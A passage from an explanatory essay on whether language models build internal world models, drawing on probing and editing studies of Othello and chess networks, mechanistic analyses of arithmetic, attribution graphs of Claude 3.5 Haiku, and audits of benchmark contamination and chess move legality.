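This discovery also made the edits much simpler. To turn a disc from "theirs" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" on that square to the activations at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) reproduced both the linear probes and nearly perfect edits.

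The simpler edit is also better evidence because it uses the same direction for a given square in every game. The moves that become legal when a disc changes sides depend on the discs around it, and the added vector contains no information about those discs. The network must therefore combine the altered square with its representation of the other squares.

It is less clear whether the network represents a board, with squares next to each other, or just 64 separate facts. When Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes, neighbouring squares tended to lie close together in a rough grid, but a jumbled version of the grid appeared even for the untrained network. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) point out that separate linear probes miss some of the game's structure, since squares and colours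 are distinct concepts.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit can have the intended effect even if the network never uses the record the researcher thinks she has changed.

A hypothetical network has two activations. The first, *a*₁, is 1 when the disc on D5 is black and −1 when it is white, but no later layer reads it. The second, *a*₂, would change the predicted moves if it were active, but it is 0 in every real game. A researcher wants to make a game with a white disc on D5 look like one with a black disc. She chooses the direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The projection of the activations onto *v* is −1/√2 for the white-disc game and 1/√2 for the black-disc game. The difference is √2, so she adds √2*v* = (1, 1) to the white-disc activations, which changes them from (−1, 0) to (0, 1).

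Now *a*₂ is active, and the network predicts moves as if the disc were black. The researcher has combined a record of the disc that no later layer reads with a pathway that is normally inactive. She would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the network records the disc along *v* and uses that record.

Makelov and colleagues found such cases in two language tasks, identifying the indirect object of a sentence and recalling facts. Their explanation also accounts for a puzzling result by other researchers, who edited weights where a fact did not seem to be stored and still changed the fact that the language model stated.

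The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem. They change the residual stream, a running total that every layer adds its results to and later layers use as input, and Makelov and colleagues argue that edits there are less prone to the illusion. The directions also come from probes trained to read the board. Giving weight to a number that never varies would not help such a probe, whereas a search for any direction that changes the output might well pick one out.

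The edits seem much more likely to act on the network's normal mechanism for finding legal moves than on an unused one. A large enough addition to the activations could push them outside their normal range and trigger an unused pathway. But that pathway would have to produce the right moves for each square and every arrangement of discs around it, including impossible ones, so it would have to be almost as good as the normal mechanism.

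### Chess and the strength of the players

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that these techniques worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the network had been trained on too few games, so he trained new networks on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many, to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

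The larger of his two networks, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying games from memory. Linear probes of the network correctly identified what was on 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes of an untrained network. So a network trained on human games can still form an accurate record of the board.

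Karvonen edited the network by choosing a piece it was about to move and subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square. He left the written record of the game unchanged and sampled five moves from each of 5,000 positions. When judged against a board without the piece, 92.0% of the edited network's moves were legal, compared with 40.5% of the unedited network's.

This improvement overstates how much the edit changed the network's record of the board. The unedited network did badly mainly because it kept moving the missing piece, so an edit that only discouraged it from moving that piece would also have raised the score. Comparing the edited network's moves against both boards gives better evidence. On the real board, 14.6% of them were illegal, but only 8.0% were illegal on the altered board. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore have been legal only with the piece gone,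 for example because the queen moved onto the square where a pawn had stood. When Karvonen deleted one pawn, the network's record of the other pawns also became less distinct.

A network that predicts moves in human games can do better if it estimates how good the players are. Karvonen trained probes to distinguish games in which White had a rating below 1550 from those with a rating above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for probes on an untrained network. He then averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the activations as the network played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level.

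| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

These are win rates for the larger network, with draws counted as half a win. One vector, which contains nothing about any particular position, recovered about half of the drop in win rate on unusual boards, so at least that half cannot have come from a lack of chess knowledge. A tester who saw only the column without edits might have concluded that the network could play only familiar openings. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network predicts the play of weak players, and his probe did classify 99.4% of such games as low-skill. This illustrates the distinction between competence and performance, with evidence from inside the network of what lowered performance.

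### A board computed by local rules

The edits show that the Othello network uses its record of the board, but they don't show how it computes that record from the moves. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Their best guess was that the network applies many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board, though they could not rule out a more general procedure as well.

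One of these rules applies when the opponent has just played A4 and B4 and C4 both hold discs. It pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess, because the new disc must have trapped at least one other disc and this line is one of the few places where it could have. When the guess is wrong, as it sometimes is, the network takes more layers to reach the right answer. In many games, the probes' readings of a square rose and fell from layer to layer, as they would if the network were adding up rules that are only usually right.

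Lin and colleagues also studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal when a line of opposing discs starts next to the chosen square and ends at one of the player's own discs, and the board has 1,036 such patterns. For 75.2% of them, the researchers found a neuron, a single unit in a layer, that almost perfectly detected a group of patterns making the same move legal. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later.

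Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting each neuron with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, at most four questions in a row were enough to predict 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares away from the centre, the move lost more than nine-tenths of its probability in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 7.9% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore help the network apply the rules that describe them, but in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without them. They conclude that the network has other mechanisms, and cite Maar (2025) on one that is not rule-based and tracks changes of ownership over many moves.

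Readers of the post by Lin and colleagues replied that a general procedure might look like this inside a network. A person updates the board one move at a time, but a game can last 60 moves and a network with eight layers can carry out only eight steps in sequence, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. A compiled computer program also performs a long series of small checks, and if it performed them all at once, the procedure behind them would be hard to recognise.

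This reply is convincing for legal moves. Writing out the single rule about trapping discs for every square produces the 1,036 patterns. From a corner, for example, the trapped line can run in three directions and contain one to six discs, which makes 18 patterns. A network that checks every square at once needs separate machinery for each pattern, even if it has learned the rule perfectly. The reply is less convincing for the ownership of discs, because a rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer is not just one part of a correct procedure.

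### Whether such a board is a world model

The network's record of the board represents the state of the game, and the network uses it to choose moves. Both are true however the network computes the record. Similarly, a weather map drawn from dozens of rules of thumb is still a map, as long as it is mostly accurate and forecasters rely on it.

A world model also has to represent how states change, and the network does this less fully. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a family of Othello-like games by three parts: a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal on any board, and a rule for how a move changes the board. The network's version of the legal-move rule passes the test that the edits provide, but the edits do not test its version of the update rule. One reader of the post on heuristics pointed out that the network cannot apply the next move to the finished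 board from the previous move, because it finishes that board only in a late layer, too late for the early layers that need it. For each new position, it must work out the board again from the list of moves and partly computed information.

So the network has an accurate record of the board, but only an approximate substitute for a model of how moves change it. It handles boards that no game could produce, so its grasp of Othello is not a facade. But much of its knowledge seems to be tied to particular squares, and there is no reason to expect it to play on a larger board, as a person who knows the trapping rule could.

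If the record depends on imperfect rules, it should be less reliable in some positions than in others. The second half of the game seems to be harder. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes lost accuracy there, and that the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where the whole board was correct. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the much lower error rate reported by Li and colleagues, who checked only the top-ranked move in each position.

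Even so, the network uses its record of the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. An illegal move near the end therefore does not mean that the network has no such record.

Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, trapping no opposing pieces, and moving out of turn. The probes succeeded, so the activations contain information about the rules as well as the board. The researchers did not test by intervention whether the network uses that information, but left that to future work.

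### From one game to general language models

These studies show that a network trained only to predict the next token can form and use a record of the state behind the tokens without receiving that state as input. This answers a common objection in principle, but the studies provide much less evidence about how often general language models form and use such records.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text did not help, and it often made the models worse when they had few games to learn from. Models that had to predict two moves in a row had higher error rates, between 2.8% and 6.2% even after the full training.

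Their main claim is that the models reach up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which they take as stronger evidence for a world model than earlier probes provided. They matched the models' activations to each other, not to the true board as the name suggests. They took the final-layer activations of two models, learned a linear map from one set to the other without using information about which activations came from the same position, and measured how similar the two sets then were. The score is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The unsupervised scores in the results table range from 72.6% to 97.2%.

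Two models can have similar activations without either of them representing the board. For example, both might track the number of moves played or have learned the same shortcut. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time. BART and Mistral had the highest similarity score, but each was wrong on about a third of its moves, so what they shared was not an accurate representation of the board. The study shows that large models of different designs can learn the game, but probes and edits remain better evidence of what such models represent.

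The Othello network may also have unusually large capacity for its task. Lin and colleagues note that a network of the same size can learn chess, which has nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times as many possible games. The Othello network can therefore store a separate rule for almost every local pattern. A general language model has to fit thousands of subjects into its weights. As a result, it may learn general procedures, which take up less space, or it may have too few heuristics for each subject.

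The choice of training games matters too. Random play covers the possibilities of Othello far more evenly than people's writing covers most subjects, so championship games are probably a better comparison for language models. The network trained on championship games got about one square in eleven wrong, as measured by the best probe, and a network of this kind completely failed the consistency tests by Vafa and colleagues. Karvonen's chess results suggest that a very large amount of human data can make up for uneven coverage, at least when the rules are fixed and every game is recorded in full. We might therefore expect language models to have good internal records of simple situations that people describe often and in full, and patchy records of others.

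This expectation is hard to check with the same methods. Karvonen could label every square of every position and work out which moves removing a pawn would allow. Nobody can list the full state of a conversation about a lawsuit or an illness, so researchers can look only for the parts they have thought to define.

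## Tracing how a network reaches its answer

Researchers can pick a narrow task, such as adding two numbers, and work out each step a language model takes between the question and the answer, rather than look for its record of a whole situation. This work is known as mechanistic interpretability. If it succeeds, it shows whether an answer came from a stored list, a collection of heuristics or a general procedure, which bears directly on the charge that a model's competence is a facade.

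### Addition on a clock face

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because a clock starts again after twelve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 70 comes after 69.

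By the end of training, the network also got nearly all the other sums right. The researchers examined its weights and found that it places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

The network uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *n* is *n* × *k* steps round, where a step is 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.19°. For *k* = 14, the number 70 is 980 steps round, which is eight full turns and 76 steps, so it sits at 242.1°. The number 60 sits at 49 steps, or 156.1°. Adding 76 and 49 gives 125 steps, which is one full turn and 12 steps, so the sum sits at 38.2°. The number 17 is at the same point, because 17 × 14 is 238 steps, or two full turns and 12 steps.

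The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

For 70 and 60, this gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar formula gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On this circle, 17 scores 1, the maximum, but 9 and 25 are only one step away and score 0.998. To separate them, the network adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5, while 9 and 25 would score about 1.4.

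To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five made its penalty much larger. Removing everything except the five made the penalty 70% smaller, so the rest of the output had been hurting the network's performance.

This network has a procedure that works for every pair of numbers on its clock, so it is not a facade. The procedure is still narrow, because the network's weights contain angles based on 113, which would give wrong answers on a clock with 114 hours.

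### From a list of answers to a rule

The network did not start with this procedure. It memorised the training sums in its first 1,400 passes through them, but did badly on new sums until about pass 9,400, when its performance on them began to improve rapidly. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been changing throughout the apparent standstill. At each stage, they removed the five frequencies from its output and checked its answers to the training sums. Removing the frequencies did not harm its answers during the first 1,400 passes, but did more and more harm after that, so the network was increasingly using rotation even for sums it had already memorised.

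Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, probably caused the change. Rotation needs smaller weights than a long list of memorised answers, so weight decay pushes the network towards rotation once both methods work. Performance on new sums jumped only when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers.

Someone who tested the network at pass 9,000 would have found perfect answers to the practised sums and poor answers to the rest. A facade would give the same results, so the tester would have concluded that the network had no general procedure, when most of one was already in place.

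Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never got past memorising. With enough training sums, the delay disappeared, and performance on old and new sums improved together. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites an earlier finding that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same clock addition. So even for this tiny task, tracing one network does not reveal how another does it.

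### Arithmetic by a bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". They chose problems in which each number is a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one run, without writing out any working.

The researchers first looked for the components that affect the answer by running a model on one arithmetic problem, replacing one component's activations with those from a different problem, and measuring how far the answer shifted. In Meta's Llama3-8B, a few components copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Neurons in the second half of the network then raise the scores of particular answers.

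When the researchers replaced the activity of each component outside this circuit with that component's average, the circuit recovered 96% of the correct answer's normal score. This figure measures the whole circuit's contribution, whatever method the circuit uses, and not the share of correct answers that heuristics explain.

The evidence for heuristics comes from individual neurons. About 200 in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the circuit to work well. One of them is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the answer is a multiple of 8 or when the two numbers are equal. Each raises the correct answer's score only slightly, but together they give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind.

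The matching was fairly generous, since a neuron qualified if a rule fitted at least 60% of the problems that activated it most strongly, and the researchers had a long list of rules to try. Switching neurons off gave better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In another test, they chose neurons whose rules applied to the particular problem. In Pythia-6.9B, an openly published research model, switching off 25 of these in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

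These experiments show that the model depends on the neurons and that each neuron's effect is fairly specific. They do not give a single figure for how much of the model's accuracy comes from heuristics. The rules also explain the model's mistakes poorly. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that it failed where too few rules applied. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the failed problems, but that does not explain why the model chose a particular wrong answer.

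The weaker models' scores show that performance can be misleading. Pythia-6.9B got 75% of division problems right but only 4% of subtractions. The division problems required whole-number answers, and half of the answers were 0. A model could therefore score fairly well on division by answering 0 whenever the second number was larger than the first.

Pythia's developers also saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Nikankin and colleagues found that the earliest copy that could do arithmetic reasonably well already used the heuristics, and that the final set built up gradually from there. They saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different method, or of a switch like the clock network's from a list to a rule.

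### Numbers on a helix

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, and argued that all three use a version of the clock method.

The models' activations for a number form a kind of helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, combining a line that rises with the number's size and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of ten, 7, 17 and 27 are all at the same point, so this circle gives the last digit. To add 47 and 38, a model could start at 0 on the circle of ten and move seven places and then eight more, which ends at 5. On the circle of 100, it could move 47 places and then 38 more, which ends at 85.

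The line and the four circles take only nine numbers to describe, one for the line and two for each circle. To test whether GPT-J uses the line and circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activations with a nine-number reconstruction of the right number's activations, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose.

| What replaced the activations for the first number | Rise in the right answer's score |
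|---|---|
| The model's own activations for the right number | 8.34 |
| The line and four circles | 7.21 |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A nine-term polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix therefore contains most of the information about the number that GPT-J uses. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so not just any sufficiently flexible shape would have worked.

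The researchers then followed the numbers through GPT-J's 28 layers. Components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a new helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric formulas as the clock network. They also accept that the models may also use methods other than the clock method, particularly Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had a weaker effect on the answer.

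### Whether the two accounts conflict

Much of the evidence for heuristics and for helices could come from the same neurons. Suppose a neuron reads the circle of ten for the sum *s* and computes cos(36° × (*s* − 5)). The result is 1 if the sum ends in 5, 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for every other digit. If the neuron activates only when the result is above 0.9, it responds only to sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would list it as a heuristic for answers ending in 5, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would list it as a neuron that reads the helix. A neuron that reads the circle of 100 could also look like a heuristic for answers between 80 and 99.

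Nikankin and colleagues accept that some heuristics rely on such repeating patterns but argue that the patterns are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix study partly supports this. The helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on three of the five other tasks they tried, including division by 5, so the models must represent something more about numbers.

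The main disagreement is about how the model combines two numbers' helices into a new one, a step that nobody has isolated. If a few operations rotate one helix by the other, the model has a general procedure for adding numbers in this range, and the specialised neurons only read out the result. If hundreds of neurons each build a piece of the new helix that is right for some pairs of numbers, then a bag of heuristics produces the helix. The same ambiguity arose with the Othello network, where a single rule about trapping discs could look like many local rules.

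The evidence that models have a general way of representing numbers is currently stronger than the evidence that they have a general way of adding them. A model that only stored a list of sums would not need such a representation. A model could easily memorise the 10,000 sums in the helix study, so its accuracy alone would not have shown that it had one.

Neither study found a procedure that works for numbers of any length, like the one taught in schools. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when the numbers went up to 99 and the prompt included instructions. It got 23% right in the study of heuristics, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions. The instructions probably account for some of the gap, but GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. Dennett's warning about extrapolating from a sample of answers applies well to this model, even though its arithmetic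 has considerable internal structure.

### Building an attribution graph

Addition suits this kind of research because the researcher knows every possible question and answer in advance. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a method for tracing answers on almost any subject. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

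Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a replacement for the neurons, made up of as many as 30 million "features", to reproduce the neurons' effects with only a few features active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas, and researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them.

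For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one by multiplying the feature's activity by the weight of the connection. Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5. It then contributes 1.5. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.8 and the "Dallas" feature directly contributes 0.4, "say Austin" receives a total of 2.7, about 15% of it directly from the "Dallas" feature.

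The attribution graph shows features as points and these contributions as the lines between them. A short prompt can produce millions of lines. A program removes the least important points, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The researchers then group related features by hand until the diagram is small enough to read.

The stand-in does not reproduce the original model exactly. In a test on a smaller research model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, after the team excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, the researchers make the outputs match by adding a correction wherever the two models differ. These corrections have no interpretation, so they mark the parts of the calculation that the graph leaves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even when the outputs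 match, the two models can still produce them through different mechanisms. They treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to output "Austin" whenever "Dallas" and "capital" appear together, without using the state.

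Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The other route is more direct and runs in parallel. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

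In the most informative test, the researchers first ran the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

A stored pairing of Dallas with Austin could not have produced this answer. The model must have a step that takes a state, even one the prompt does not mention, and returns its capital. The edit is unlikely to have worked through a normally unused pathway, as in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, because the California features came from an ordinary prompt in which the model was already using them.

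The result is evidence that the model has organised knowledge about places, which is one ingredient of a world model. It does not show that the model represents how that world could change, for example what would follow if Texas moved its capital. It does show that reasoning and a shortcut can both contribute to the same answer, so we can't assume that a model used only one of them.

### Rhymes planned ahead and sums added in parallel

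Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a model that produces one token at a time can plan by having Claude 3.5 Haiku write rhyming couplets. In one, the first line ends in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". It could have done this without planning, by writing most of the second line and only then looking for a rhyme.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" from another poem changed the probability of the final word. The same edit had no effect elsewhere in the line, so the model seems to have chosen the final word at the line break. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the stand-in may have lacked features for the words it planned.

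These features represent a word the model has not yet written, and the model uses them to decide what to write. That undermines the argument that next-token prediction rules out looking ahead. But the word is part of the model's own text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model can plan in a world outside the text, as a taxi driver does when choosing a route.

Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed two routes in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The estimate only needs to narrow the total to ten consecutive numbers, because only one of them ends in 5. This fits the earlier studies well, since the two routes resemble both the line and the circle of ten on the helix and the heuristics for ranges and last digits.

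The features for the last digit were also active in texts that do not mention a sum, such as citations in which the model had to work out a year from a journal's volume number. The rule is narrow, since it covers only adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but the model uses it wherever such numbers need adding.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. People describe this method in the texts the model was trained on, but the graph showed no such steps. The models that defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it had a similar gap between what they could state and what they did. Here, though, the answer was right, and the explanation would have been good advice for a pupil. So a language model's account of its own method is poor evidence about that method, whether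 the account sounds sophisticated or crude.

### The same picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give an example of how little good outputs can reveal about a network's internal workings. They compared small networks that draw a picture by calculating the colour of each point from its position. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved some of these networks by repeatedly choosing which of several slightly altered pictures to keep. The researchers then used ordinary training to teach other networks to draw the same pictures.

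Two of the networks drew practically the same skull, but changing one weight at a time had very different effects on them. In the Picbreeder network, one weight could open and close the mouth while the rest of the skull stayed intact, whereas similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one part of the picture disturbs others that should be independent. A network that recorded the taxi's position differently for journeys from Church than for journeys from Bridge would have a fractured representation.

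Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary training produces this kind of disorder in large models too, and that it makes them worse at handling new cases and learning new things. Their experiments don't establish this. Each network had to draw only one picture and had no unseen cases to get right, so little in the training favoured an orderly solution. The Picbreeder networks also descended from networks that had drawn many other pictures. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the training method itself caused the disorder. For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on examples of uneven behaviour, which could also be explained by a partial world model or one that the system doesn't use.

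The traced language models provide mixed evidence on the hypothesis. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same California features whether they came from the prompt about Oakland or were edited into the one about Dallas, which suggests a single shared representation. In GPT-J, the number helix supports both addition and subtraction. But in Llama3-8B, about 45% of the neurons that matter for each arithmetic operation matter only for that operation. Some of this specialization is unavoidable because different operations need different answers, but the model could also be storing the same fact about numbers several times.

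### What tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Tracing can therefore establish that a mechanism exists, but not yet how much of a model's behaviour depends on such mechanisms.

Part of the difficulty is that the method doesn't explain the model's attention components, which determine what information moves from one word to another. The graphs are built with those selections held fixed, so they can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why it was moved there. For some tasks, selecting the relevant information may be most of the computation.

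The stand-in can also misrepresent the steps it does include. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the kind of stand-in that Anthropic used on a toy network whose true mechanism was known. The stand-in reproduced the network's outputs but represented a multi-step calculation as a sum of single steps. Keeping the number of active features low encouraged this, because one direct connection can use fewer features than a chain. The post also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

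An error of this kind would make a model look more like a lookup table than it is. It therefore gives little reason to doubt the route from Dallas through Texas, which the team also confirmed in the original model. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because the stand-in might have created some of it by merging two steps into one.

Some of the follow-up tests are also weaker than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin".

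Other researchers can now check the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. But replication does not remove the bias in which examples people publish. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. A graph is readable if it shows a short chain of recognisable steps, but nobody can summarise one that shows a thousand small rules each adding a little to the answer. The published cases may therefore make language models look more orderly than they are. The prompts on which the method failed do not show that the models are disorderly, since an orderly mechanism can also be unreadable if it depends on attention or on features that the stand-in lacks.

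## How deployed systems do on tasks they were not prepared for

Most of the networks that researchers have probed, edited or traced are small or no longer current, and the researchers chose the tasks. The public record of commercial systems provides less evidence about their internal mechanisms but covers far more tasks. If Dennett's charge is right, these systems should score well on tests their builders could anticipate and do very badly on others.

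### A coding test with public answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A system receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a repair. Hidden tests check the repair. Developers routinely quoted scores on the benchmark when they released new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped doing so.

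Because the projects are public, their repairs can end up in models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each of the three reproduced the original repair or details of the problem's wording for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the problem's ID.

OpenAI also had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentioned, so correct repairs that used any other name failed. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, and failing them is hardly evidence that a model cannot program.

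GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the problem did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the project's release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, a small part of the roughly 80% that the best models scored. Exposure may also have helped with ordinary problems, but the audit did not estimate how much it contributed to the total score.

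OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which had shown fewer signs of exposure. But scores on its 731 public tasks have also risen, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for flaws too. As with the altered school mathematics problems, a test becomes less informative once developers know its contents.

### Illegal moves in chess

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models lack world models altogether. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some part of the world, such as the board position that an ordinary chess program stores. He argues that language models instead play chess by imitating recorded games. This works in the opening, where millions of games begin with the same few sequences of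 moves, but by the middle of a game the position is usually new, and the models start to make illegal moves.

In Marcus's best example, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made exactly that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an early reasoning model, to play illegally after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus finds the same weakness outside chess. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, Claude announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days.

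This argument is better than one based only on mistakes, because imitation would explain both the good openings and the bad middle games. It also implies that a model without an explicit board should keep making illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. An independent website, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal.

| Model | Released | Games | Legal first attempts |
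|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | November 2022 | 299 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 86.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | August 2025 | 54 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | August 2025 | 22 | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% |

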